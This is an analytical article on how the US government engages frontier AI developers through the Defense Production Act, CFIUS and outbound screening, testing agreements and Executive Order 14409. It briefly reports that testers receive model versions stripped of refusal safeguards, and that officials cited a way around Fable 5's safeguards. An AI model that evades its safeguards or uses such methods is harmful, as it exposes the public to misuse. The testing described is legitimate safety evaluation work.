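# State involvement in frontier AI development: government agreements and investment screening

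## The main forms of state involvement

State involvement in frontier AI development means governments examining, buying, restricting, directing or part-owning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and reviewing investment in the companies that build them. Companies that train such systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI developers. Most of the leading developers are American or American-owned, so the United States accounts for most of the recorded dealings. It remains unclear how far governments want to control what the companies build and release, and whether an agreement with a developer can serve the same purpose as a national security review of investors.

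Military use is the clearest reason for governments to take an interest in frontier AI. Anthropic had already deployed its Claude models in classified government systems when it got into a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 over its refusal to support mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the Cairo Review, treats the dispute as one over whether the supplier or the state that has come to rely on it draws the line between lawful use and safe use.

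Cyber capability is a second reason for state involvement. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, and supplied it only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. By June the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Such a model is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a government will want to use it and to keep it from others. It needs different instruments for these aims, one to secure its own access and another to restrict access by others.

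The leading developers are also tied into the wider economy through cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and the software of large businesses, and only a handful of cloud companies can host their training and deployment. Governments depend on the same few firms. An agency that dislikes one vendor's terms for office software can go elsewhere, but there are only three or four frontier AI suppliers, so a single refusal can seriously limit its options.

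### From a memorandum to full ownership

Seven forms of involvement cover nearly everything that governments have done or proposed. In order of legal grip, loosest first:

- A memorandum of understanding records what a government and a company intend to do together. It usually creates no duty that a court would enforce.
- A testing agreement lets a government body examine a model, often before release. In the United States that body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which took the name CAISSI later in 2026.
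- A purchase contract makes the government a customer. Its terms settle what officials may do with the model and what the supplier may forbid.
- A licence requirement bars a company from some act, such as an export, until the government gives permission.
- Compelled production obliges a company to accept a government order, or to fill it ahead of other customers' orders.
- A shareholding gives the government part of the company's equity, with or without votes. A golden share is a small or symbolic stake that carries a veto over named decisions.
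- Full ownership puts the whole company in the state's hands, including the choice of who runs it.

State involvement can take the form of access, influence, control or ownership, terms that writers on the subject often blur. A state has access when it can inspect or use a model. It has influence when the developer takes its wishes into account but could still refuse. It has control when it can settle a matter against the developer's will, for instance whether a model goes on sale. Ownership is legal title to all or part of the company. Li (2026) observes in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly want a say in when frontier systems come out, who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted. A "say" could mean influence or control, and the difference is important because a developer can still refuse a state that has only influence.

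None of the four forms of involvement guarantees another. A state that is a passive shareholder owns part of a company but doesn't control it. The White House's June 2026 executive order on frontier models roughly provides for access without control. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects any licensing or clearance requirement and sets up a voluntary 30-day process through which developers can show models to the government before release. The Chinese state has control with little ownership. It can put pressure on private developers through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review essay calls this "state steering" and argues that a formal takeover could cause a Chinese developer to lose its best researchers and slow its work. If that is right, we can infer very little about how much a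 state controls from its lack of shareholdings.

The same essay predicts that Washington will increase its control in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and testing. The second is conditional permission for some training runs and releases. The third is operational integration, with classified versions and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would come only after a crisis or after the earlier stages had failed. The essay calls the gradual part soft nationalization, meaning a rise in government control through many separate measures while the companies stay in private hands. The categories are useful, but events have not followed the predicted order. Claude was already being used in classified settings, which belongs to the third stage, before the government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in mid-2026, which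 belongs to the second. President Trump's interest in public equity stakes in the leading developers also surfaced that June, although the milder measures had not failed. A government seems to use whichever measure is most readily available, so the list above is better read as a set of options than as a sequence.

### Three flows of money

Investment is also relevant to state involvement, because whoever funds a developer may gain influence over it or knowledge of its technology. Investment money can move in three ways, and US law treats each differently.

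The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign investment in US companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), its jurisdiction covers deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, certain smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land. The President can block a deal on security grounds.

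The United States has reviewed outbound investment only since January 2025. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury's programme bans certain investments in China-linked entities that work on semiconductors, AI systems or quantum technology, and requires notice of others.

The United States has no general security review for Americans' investments in domestic companies. If a Singaporean fund and a Texan billionaire each bought a tenth of a frontier developer and each took a seat on its board, CFIUS might review the fund's investment but not the billionaire's, even though both would have access to the same information. They are treated differently because an American investor is within reach of American courts and owes nothing to a foreign government. That reasoning addresses espionage fairly well, but not the concern that a private owner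 of any nationality might release a dangerous model or refuse to serve the state.

Agreements and contracts with developers partly fill this gap. A testing agreement lets officials examine models built with domestic capital, and a purchase contract can set security conditions and permitted uses. But both concern the model, and neither lets the government decide who may own the company. They also rest on consent in a way that CFIUS conditions do not. An investor who accepts a mitigation agreement, the binding set of conditions under which a reviewed deal can go ahead, knows that the President could otherwise stop the deal. No statute backs a testing agreement with a comparable threat.

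The sale of U.S. Steel shows how much the government's leverage over a company can depend on the buyer's nationality. President Biden blocked the purchase by Nippon Steel of Japan. President Trump reopened the CFIUS review and reversed Biden's order, and a national security agreement now gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel. If the buyer had been American, CFIUS would have had no deal to review, and the government could not have used the review to bargain for those rights. CFIUS likewise has nothing to review when a frontier developer raises its money at home, so officials who want leverage over that developer must get it through procurement, export controls, or the power to compel production.

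### The Defense Production Act

That last power and both kinds of investment screening are in the same statute, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let the President steer industry toward the needs of national defense. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven in 1953. The others expired, including Title II, which had let the President requisition property. The Act therefore no longer gives the President a way to seize an AI developer.

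It does allow a good deal. The table shows the parts that bear on AI companies and their standing in early December 2026.

| Part of the Act | What it allows | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Government orders that companies must accept and put first | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| Title III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force until 11 December 2026 |
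| Title VII, most sections | Definitions and surveys of industry, among other things | In force until 11 December 2026 |
| Title VII, section 721 | CFIUS review of foreign investment | Permanent |
| Title VIII | Outbound screening | Enacted December 2025; outside the Act's expiry clause; new rules due by March 2027 |

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, an agency can attach a priority rating to a contract, and the supplier must then put that work ahead of lower-rated or unrated orders, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. The President may use Title I when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists a further test, a finding that the material is scarce and critical and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship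 in the civilian market.

Lawmakers wrote those words with physical goods in mind. The words apply well to computing capacity, since a developer has a limited amount and must decide whom to serve first, but poorly to a trained model, since a copy for the government takes nothing from anyone else. They are even harder to apply to a demand that a developer supply a model on terms it offers to no one else, because that goes beyond putting an order first. Pentagon officials had roughly this kind of demand in mind when they threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026.

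The government has also used the Act, a law about production, to gather information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The temporary parts lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress restored them in November, and a defence bill in December extended them to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, which the President signed on 2 September, extended them again to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The power to put government orders first will end on that date unless Congress acts again.

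Foreign investment review does not depend on that vote. Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter* reproduces the expiry clause, which exempts section 721 by name, so the legal basis of CFIUS survived the 2025 lapse and would survive another. The clause also does not mention Title VIII, which Congress added in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) contains the text of the new title, under which the Treasury Secretary "may prohibit" certain deals and must write rules that require notice of others. The Treasury's earlier outbound rules stay in place in the meantime, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

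The United States has permanent power over foreign investment but only temporary power over domestic production. Congress probably did not design this as a single system. It added foreign investment review to the Defense Production Act in 1988, when the worry was Japanese purchases of defense suppliers, and outbound screening in 2025, when the worry was China. The Congressional Research Service notes that CFIUS operates separately from the rest of the Act. The shared statute suggests that Congress sees all three powers as serving national defense, but it is weak evidence that anyone uses them together.

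The pending DPA Modernization Act would renew the DPA's temporary parts until 2031 but confine Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A President who wanted to use Title I to compel an AI developer would first have to declare an emergency or point to one already declared. The bill would also limit the use of the DPA to buy equity, a sign that legislators expect more government shareholdings. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

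### Secrecy, pressure and stated reasons

It is hard to infer governments' aims from these dealings because some of the documents are not public. Title VIII exempts investors' filings from public disclosure. The June 2026 order puts pre-release testing under classified benchmarking and confidentiality protections. Even the existence of an agreement can be awkward to announce. The Commerce Department, for example, posted a page saying that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations, then took it down shortly afterwards. Even if a published agreement gives the government no power to delay a release, an unpublished annex or an unwritten understanding might.

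The word "voluntary" needs the same caution. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their advanced models and regular consultation before big launches, regardless of the order's terms. Developers need official goodwill for chips, electricity, building permits, contracts and access to foreign markets, so a signed agreement doesn't show whether the company was willing or felt it had no choice. Observers can learn more from a refusal, because the government then has to show what it is prepared to do in response. But refusals are rare, and companies that give way after a telephone call leave no trace, so open disputes are overrepresented in the public record.

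Officials can sincerely restrict a model for security reasons while also wanting to keep a lead over China or win better terms from a supplier. According to Anthropic, the government justified cutting access to Fable 5 by saying it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or specifics. The Cairo Review essay raises the possibility that officials also had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos. It calls this unlikely to have been the main cause, but outsiders can only guess. The scope and duration of a measure are better evidence of officials' motives than the explanation they give. Lifting a restriction once the company has fixed the flaw is consistent with concern about the flaw, whereas keeping it in place after the fix means officials wanted something else as well.

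## Why governments make agreements with AI developers: five explanations

Officials' stated reasons are a poor guide to their aims, so it helps to work out beforehand how a government with a particular aim would behave. Researchers and commentators have attributed several aims to governments, and legal scholars have asked how far the US Constitution would let a government pursue them. These arguments can't establish what any government wants, but without them it is hard to know which facts would count as evidence of its aims.

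### Soft nationalization

In 2024, Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis set out the idea of soft nationalization in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had predicted that the US government would merge the leading developers into one state project like the Manhattan Project. Cheng and Katzke thought the government would instead gain much of the same power more slowly and without owning the companies.

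The argument starts from the fact that private American companies lead the field and will probably be the first to build AI that changes the balance of power between countries, for example through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The US government has treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades, so it will want more say over these companies as their models improve. But it won't want to slow them down while China is competing, and a government takeover could do so by removing competition and commercial incentives. A takeover would also be very hard to carry out because the companies are worth more than a trillion dollars and their AI work is integrated with the rest of their business. Officials will therefore choose measures just strong enough to address current dangers, and add others as new dangers appear.

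Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of such measures, which they call policy levers, in four groups:

- Management: oversight, a part in running the company, and joint projects.
- Operations: limits on development, customers, uses and computing power.
- Security: rules for staff, research and information, cybersecurity, and the containment of models.
- Finance: shareholdings, and special treatment of profits.

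Each set runs from mild to severe. Oversight could range from regular reports to officials permanently stationed inside the company. The government could hold as little as 10 percent of the shares or buy all of them, as it did with the railway company Conrail in 1976.

Three hypothetical scenarios show how a danger would lead to a government measure. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government restricts where key researchers may work. In 2029, the government responds to intelligence about Chinese drone swarms by requiring security clearances and placing its own representatives on developers' boards. The government buys a company outright only in the last scenario, set in 2035, in which a biotechnology start-up has an AI that can design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups.

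On this view, the government can control a developer without owning it, because it cares about only some of what the developer does. It can direct work on weapons and cyber operations, and keep China from obtaining models, while leaving the company's civilian products alone. Ownership would create legal and political problems and add little security.

One reader objected that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI as a normal technology, and that officials who came to believe superintelligence was close would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answered that politicians were much less concerned than AI researchers, and would try many of the smaller measures during the three to five years they might need to catch up. That is a fair point about the order of events, but it doesn't settle the eventual outcome. Another reader thought the term "soft nationalization" covered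 too much, since governments regulate most industries heavily and sign contracts with many companies without anyone calling it nationalization. Cheng and Katzke largely conceded this. If every contract counts as soft nationalization, every contract confirms the theory. To be useful, the theory has to make the narrower prediction that government control will grow in response to security concerns and extend to decisions the company would have made differently.

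Later writers have disagreed about how willing the companies would be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts a public-private partnership in which companies profit, because Washington would want their active help, "not begrudging participation". *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) is closer to Cheng and Katzke, and sees nationalization beginning with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchases. The Cairo Review essay names four events that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Each would alarm a government for a different reason, which suggests that security is too broad a motive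 to treat as one explanation.

### Five possible aims

A government may want control for its own sake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, links centralizing AI development to "the state's monopoly on violence". If a private company could build something that rivals an army, a state that left the decisions to the company would no longer be fully sovereign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled in practice, after the government restricted Fable 5, that officials rather than companies will decide which models are too dangerous. Developers are also unlikely to escape such decisions by moving abroad. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it to be truly independent, and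 the President could block the chip exports and the transactions under existing powers.

A government that is mainly a customer worries that the supplier might serve others first, or withdraw a product in the middle of an operation. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) starts from the difficulty of drawing commercial firms into national security work. Thompson, a technology analyst, has argued that government is not the technology companies' primary customer. This arguably supports the customer explanation, because a buyer that provides a small share of a company's revenue can't rely on its spending to get good service. It therefore has reason to want firm contractual promises or a legal right to be served first. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*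 that agencies regularly use the Act to get this priority, including for software.

Officials may want agreements mainly to learn what the models can do. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the country that best understands frontier systems will probably be best placed to deploy them, so testing serves American dominance as well as safety. It proposes using Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to support a quarterly survey of developers' most capable models, including those used only internally. Section 708 would let the President arrange voluntary agreements among developers, for instance on when to hold back a dangerous model, and give participants a defence against antitrust claims.

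The government's spending fits the information explanation rather badly. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives outside researchers computing power. Federal spending on non-defence AI research is about a tenth of the $32 billion that a national commission recommended for 2026. The government also cut about a third of the staff of its main civilian cybersecurity agency. It may have started to value information only after Mythos, but a government that had long wanted to understand the technology would have spent more on research and staff.

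The fourth possible aim is economic return, together with national advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies, arguing that they trained their models on humanity's collective work. President Trump told reporters that he and Sanders "have things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to Reuters. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) makes the more conventional argument that taxpayers who bear the risk of a new technology should share in its profits. Governments can arrange this without owning shares, as the Commerce Department did under President Biden when it required chipmakers that received more than $150 million in grants to hand over part of any returns above projections. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine countries and finds that some governments buy access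 to AI from companies, some build their own systems, and some invest through state funds and state-owned enterprises. Many countries mix these approaches, so the economic motive can lead to different kinds of deals.

The remaining explanation is that companies themselves seek government involvement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects their submissions to the government. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage would endanger America's lead. Both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies learn to assess powerful models quickly and share classified intelligence about threats. On this evidence, some of what looks like state intrusion began as a request from the companies. Weaker companies are probably more willing to make agreements. Harrell believes that most chipmakers would have refused federal money in 2022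 if they had had to give up equity for it, whereas Intel gave up a stake in 2025, when it was in serious trouble. An AI developer that has fallen behind should likewise be more willing to sign than one in the lead.

### What each explanation predicts

These writers say little about foreign investors, so the last column of the table is mostly inference from their arguments.

| Main aim | Contract terms | Reaction to a refusal | Foreign investors |
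|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Any lawful use; official power to delay or override | Penalties beyond the lost contract, even if rivals will supply | Opposition to votes and board seats, including those of allies |
| Reliable supply | Priority, service levels, notice before withdrawal | A change of supplier; compulsion only if no rival will do | Acceptance if supply and secrets are safe |
| Information | Early access, reporting, confidentiality; no veto | Compulsory surveys | Disclosure of who they are; limits on their technical access |
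| Returns and advantage | Shares, profit-sharing, domestic investment | Loss of subsidies or permits | A welcome for money spent at home; resistance to foreigners taking the gains |
| Companies' own interests | Power supply, permits, legal protection | Few refusals; weaker companies sign first | Company lobbying for quick approval of their backers |

Several of these explanations predict the same behavior. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. A state that wanted control would insist on such a clause, but so would a customer who feared that a supplier might cut it off mid-operation. The government's reaction to a refusal is a better way to distinguish these two motives. Rozenshtein notes that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work when Hegseth threatened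 Anthropic with compulsion, and that it is difficult to call a company a supply-chain risk while treating its product as indispensable. An ordinary customer would pick one position, but an official who wanted to establish that no supplier may refuse could sensibly threaten both compulsion and a supply-chain-risk designation, though he might also have been bluffing to get a better contract.

*License to Model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, interprets the new US policy as seeking unfettered access for the government while limiting access for people and businesses abroad. A government could want unfettered access as either a customer or a controller. But limiting access abroad doesn't fit the role of a customer, who usually gains nothing when other buyers go without.

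Governments might also want testing before release for either information or control. If officials only want information, they should stop caring about the release date once they have the results. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the order against Fable 5 amounted to the mandatory clearance that the President's own executive order had ruled out. If so, that measure at least went beyond gathering information. Companies might also want testing, because an official examination reassures buyers and costs small competitors proportionately more.

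When a government takes shares in a developer, its voting rights matter more than the size of its stake. A government that wants money can take warrants or non-voting stock, while one that wants control will ask for a veto or a board seat. In *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026), an opponent of public shareholdings asked an advocate whether his argument applied only to the US government or to others too. The question is awkward for Washington because officials who buy shares to steer a company will find it hard to believe that a foreign state's fund has bought them only for the dividends.

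A government's opposition to Chinese investment is weak evidence for any one explanation, because it could stem from concerns about control, secrecy or economic rivalry. How the government treats passive investors from allied countries is more informative. Still, one explanation may not fit a whole government. In the United States, the Pentagon buys models, the Commerce Department tests them and the Treasury leads the review of foreign investors, so each may have a different aim.

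### Constitutional limits on a takeover

American law gives officials a strong reason to seek agreement even when they want control. In 1952 the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown* that President Truman had acted unlawfully in seizing the country's steel mills. The recent government shareholdings differ because the companies formally consented, though Harrell allows that some may have done so under duress. A company that has consented is unlikely to sue, so the courts may never rule on whether the government had the authority.

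How much the executive can do without new legislation is disputed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency has authority to restrict frontier models before they reach a regulated use such as aviation or medicine, and that Congress would have to grant that power explicitly. Nine months later the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's models, and Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), judged the legal authority plausible. A court could still agree with the earlier paper.

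The government's position under the Defense Production Act weakens as its demands go beyond priority for its own orders. Rozenshtein thinks it is arguable whether the government can demand Claude without the usual restrictions on use, because officials could call this the same product on new terms. An order to retrain the model would look much more like demanding a new product, and the regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment if a developer's training choices count as expression, which the courts have not settled. Even so, a threat can work without a sound legal basis, because defying a formal order carries criminal penalties and a company would probably have to comply under protest while it sued.

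The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which binds Congress as well as the President, also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Ilya Somin, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), argues that this plainly covers the seizure of half a company's stock, and that calling the seizure a one-time tax changes nothing. *Per Se Non-Takings*, a law review article, gives some reason for doubt, because courts routinely treat taxes and certain national security activities as outside the clause. Somin's argument seems stronger for Sanders's plan, which openly aims at control as well as revenue. Even then, the clause would not stop Congress from taking over a developer if it paid what the company was worth.

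It is less clear whether government pressure short of seizure counts as a taking. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) treats the government's stake in Intel as one, while Somin considers stakes obtained through subsidies or regulatory pressure less obviously unconstitutional. *TakeTok*, a legal comment on the forced sale of TikTok, finds little case law on whether the government owes a foreign owner compensation for such a sale, because earlier challenges to national security bans relied on free speech and due process. An investor who can't count on compensation has one more reason to accept conditions from CFIUS.

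The Takings Clause may also affect how governments collect information. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that developers depend on trade secret law to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, because copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the clause, and a secret loses its protection once it becomes public. xAI has challenged a California law under the clause because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal court declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that it threatened any actual secret, and the company appealed. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a state may sometimes make disclosure a condition of doing business there.

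A confidential testing agreement avoids most of this problem because a developer that shows a model to officials in private keeps its secret. Governments therefore have a legal reason to prefer such agreements, whatever they plan to do with the results. If they want publication, Musser suggests that legislators provide for arbitration over compensation, which the Supreme Court accepted for pesticide data. Courts have also sometimes excused the government from paying compensation in an emergency.

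### Arguments for and against state control

Thompson argues that private control of frontier AI can't last. Gruber (2026) quotes his reasoning that some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do in the world, and that a private company that developed them and dictated terms to the military would give the government every incentive to destroy the company. Thompson, in *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, accepts that Anthropic's concerns are legitimate but calls its position intolerable. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* goes further, arguing that the Constitution might require a form of nationalization if a privately controlled AI became able to wage war on its own.

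This argument depends on comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because the same chips are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. But the Cairo Review essay notes that AI companies' leaders have often compared their technology to weapons, and that each comparison strengthens the case for state authority over it. Even if the comparison holds, it supports public authority over AI's dangerous uses but doesn't show that the Pentagon should exercise that authority alone. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI, which would mean that neither the developer nor the Pentagon decides them.

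The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and softer forms of state involvement, including equity stakes. It argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. Its main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it had become so protective of existing airlines that the government should abolish it. This is good evidence against letting officials set prices and decide who may enter a market, but it is less relevant to an agreement to test models.

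The institute's argument about speech is harder to answer. The Trump administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Officials with similar power over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people. Somin similarly argues that left-wing supporters of public ownership would be giving the same power to Trump and to later presidents they might dislike just as much.

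In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, raises a more practical objection, expecting the government to get its way in any legal fight and to regret it. In the essay's imagined case, officials first force the company to supply its current model, which is out of date within months. The newer model refuses certain tasks, so officials compel the company to retrain it. Several senior researchers leave, the work slows, and investors begin to worry that the government will seize what they paid for. The company can no longer meet its commitments to buy computing power, so the government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up in charge of a developer that has lost its lead.

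This thought experiment depends on a few hundred researchers being irreplaceable and free to quit. jhallard doubts this will stay true for long, because every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research. A company with a few executives and a great deal of automated work would be much easier for a government to manage, roughly as it already manages defence contractors. A patient government might therefore get more control by leaving the developers alone for now, so we could infer little from its present restraint about how much control it eventually wants.

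## The terms of US testing agreements

The terms of a testing agreement affect what officials can do with a model now and what a developer can refuse, though they may not show whether the government eventually wants control or only information. Four sets of terms cover testing before release in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. The Commerce Department revised those and added three more developers in May 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and by August his officials had written a framework to carry it out.

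Only the executive order is public in full. The Commerce Department announced its agreements without publishing their text, and most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The table therefore includes only what officials and those sources chose to disclose about the agreements and the framework.

| | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Framework of August 2026 |
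|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Any that volunteer | Volunteers with leading closed models |
| Government access | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Subject of tests | Capabilities and safety risks | National security capabilities and risks | Advanced cyber capabilities | Mainly hacking ability |
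| Who sees results | The institute and the developer, with British involvement | CAISI, the developer and other agencies | Agencies; developers "as appropriate" | Undecided in August |
| Power to delay release | None announced | None announced | None | None reported |

### The Commerce Department's agreements

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding between each company and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and would work closely with the British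 institute to suggest safety improvements.

The announcement does not define a major model or specify a number of days. It also mentions no power to delay a release, require a fix or publish the results. The agreements may contain terms that the announcement omits, but a veto is unlikely because the memoranda are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer.

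Still, the memoranda went further than the voluntary safety commitments sixteen companies had already made to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that they let the government review models. The companies seemed content. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it was important that testing "happens at the national level". He may have meant that a developer would rather deal with one federal tester than a different one in every state.

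The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre's main work stayed much the same: it continued to test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks.

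On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders don't have the old and new wording, so they can't tell what OpenAI and Anthropic gave up or gained.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement. Developers frequently provide versions of a model without some or all of the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can measure what it would do for someone who had got past those safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May the centre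 had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that developers had not yet released.

The announcement gives no example of a test that delayed a release, and it describes any resulting product changes as voluntary. One stated purpose is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Test results are useful for that purpose even if a model turns out to be safe, which fits the information explanation better than the control one.

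The agreements came when they did partly because officials were alarmed by the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model. But Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) also traces them to a pledge the administration made in July 2025, well before Mythos, so the alarm probably sped up an existing policy.

### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that in early May the White House was considering a stronger order, which would have given the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. A later draft would have asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before release, and the signed order shortened that period to 30 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry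 representatives had argued that the longer period would slow their releases.

Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter period "a minor win" for the industry in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much like the earlier drafts, and noted that the fear of a voluntary system later becoming mandatory remained.

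*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out in Section 1 a policy of avoiding burdensome regulation while working with companies to protect computer systems and American intellectual property. To defend those systems, Section 2 requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Early access fits this plan because defenders need time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model.

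Section 3 deals with access to models, and each of its clauses does something different.

Section 3(a) requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies. A model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the definition, even though CAISI tests for biological risks. Developers receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify.

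**Section 3(b)(i)** lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It doesn't oblige the developer to ask.

Section 3(b)(ii) of the order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The public gets access only after those partners, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' period, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less and still comply. Any access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model.

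Under Section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. This clause has the most potential for control because it governs who may use a model, while testing measures what the model can do.

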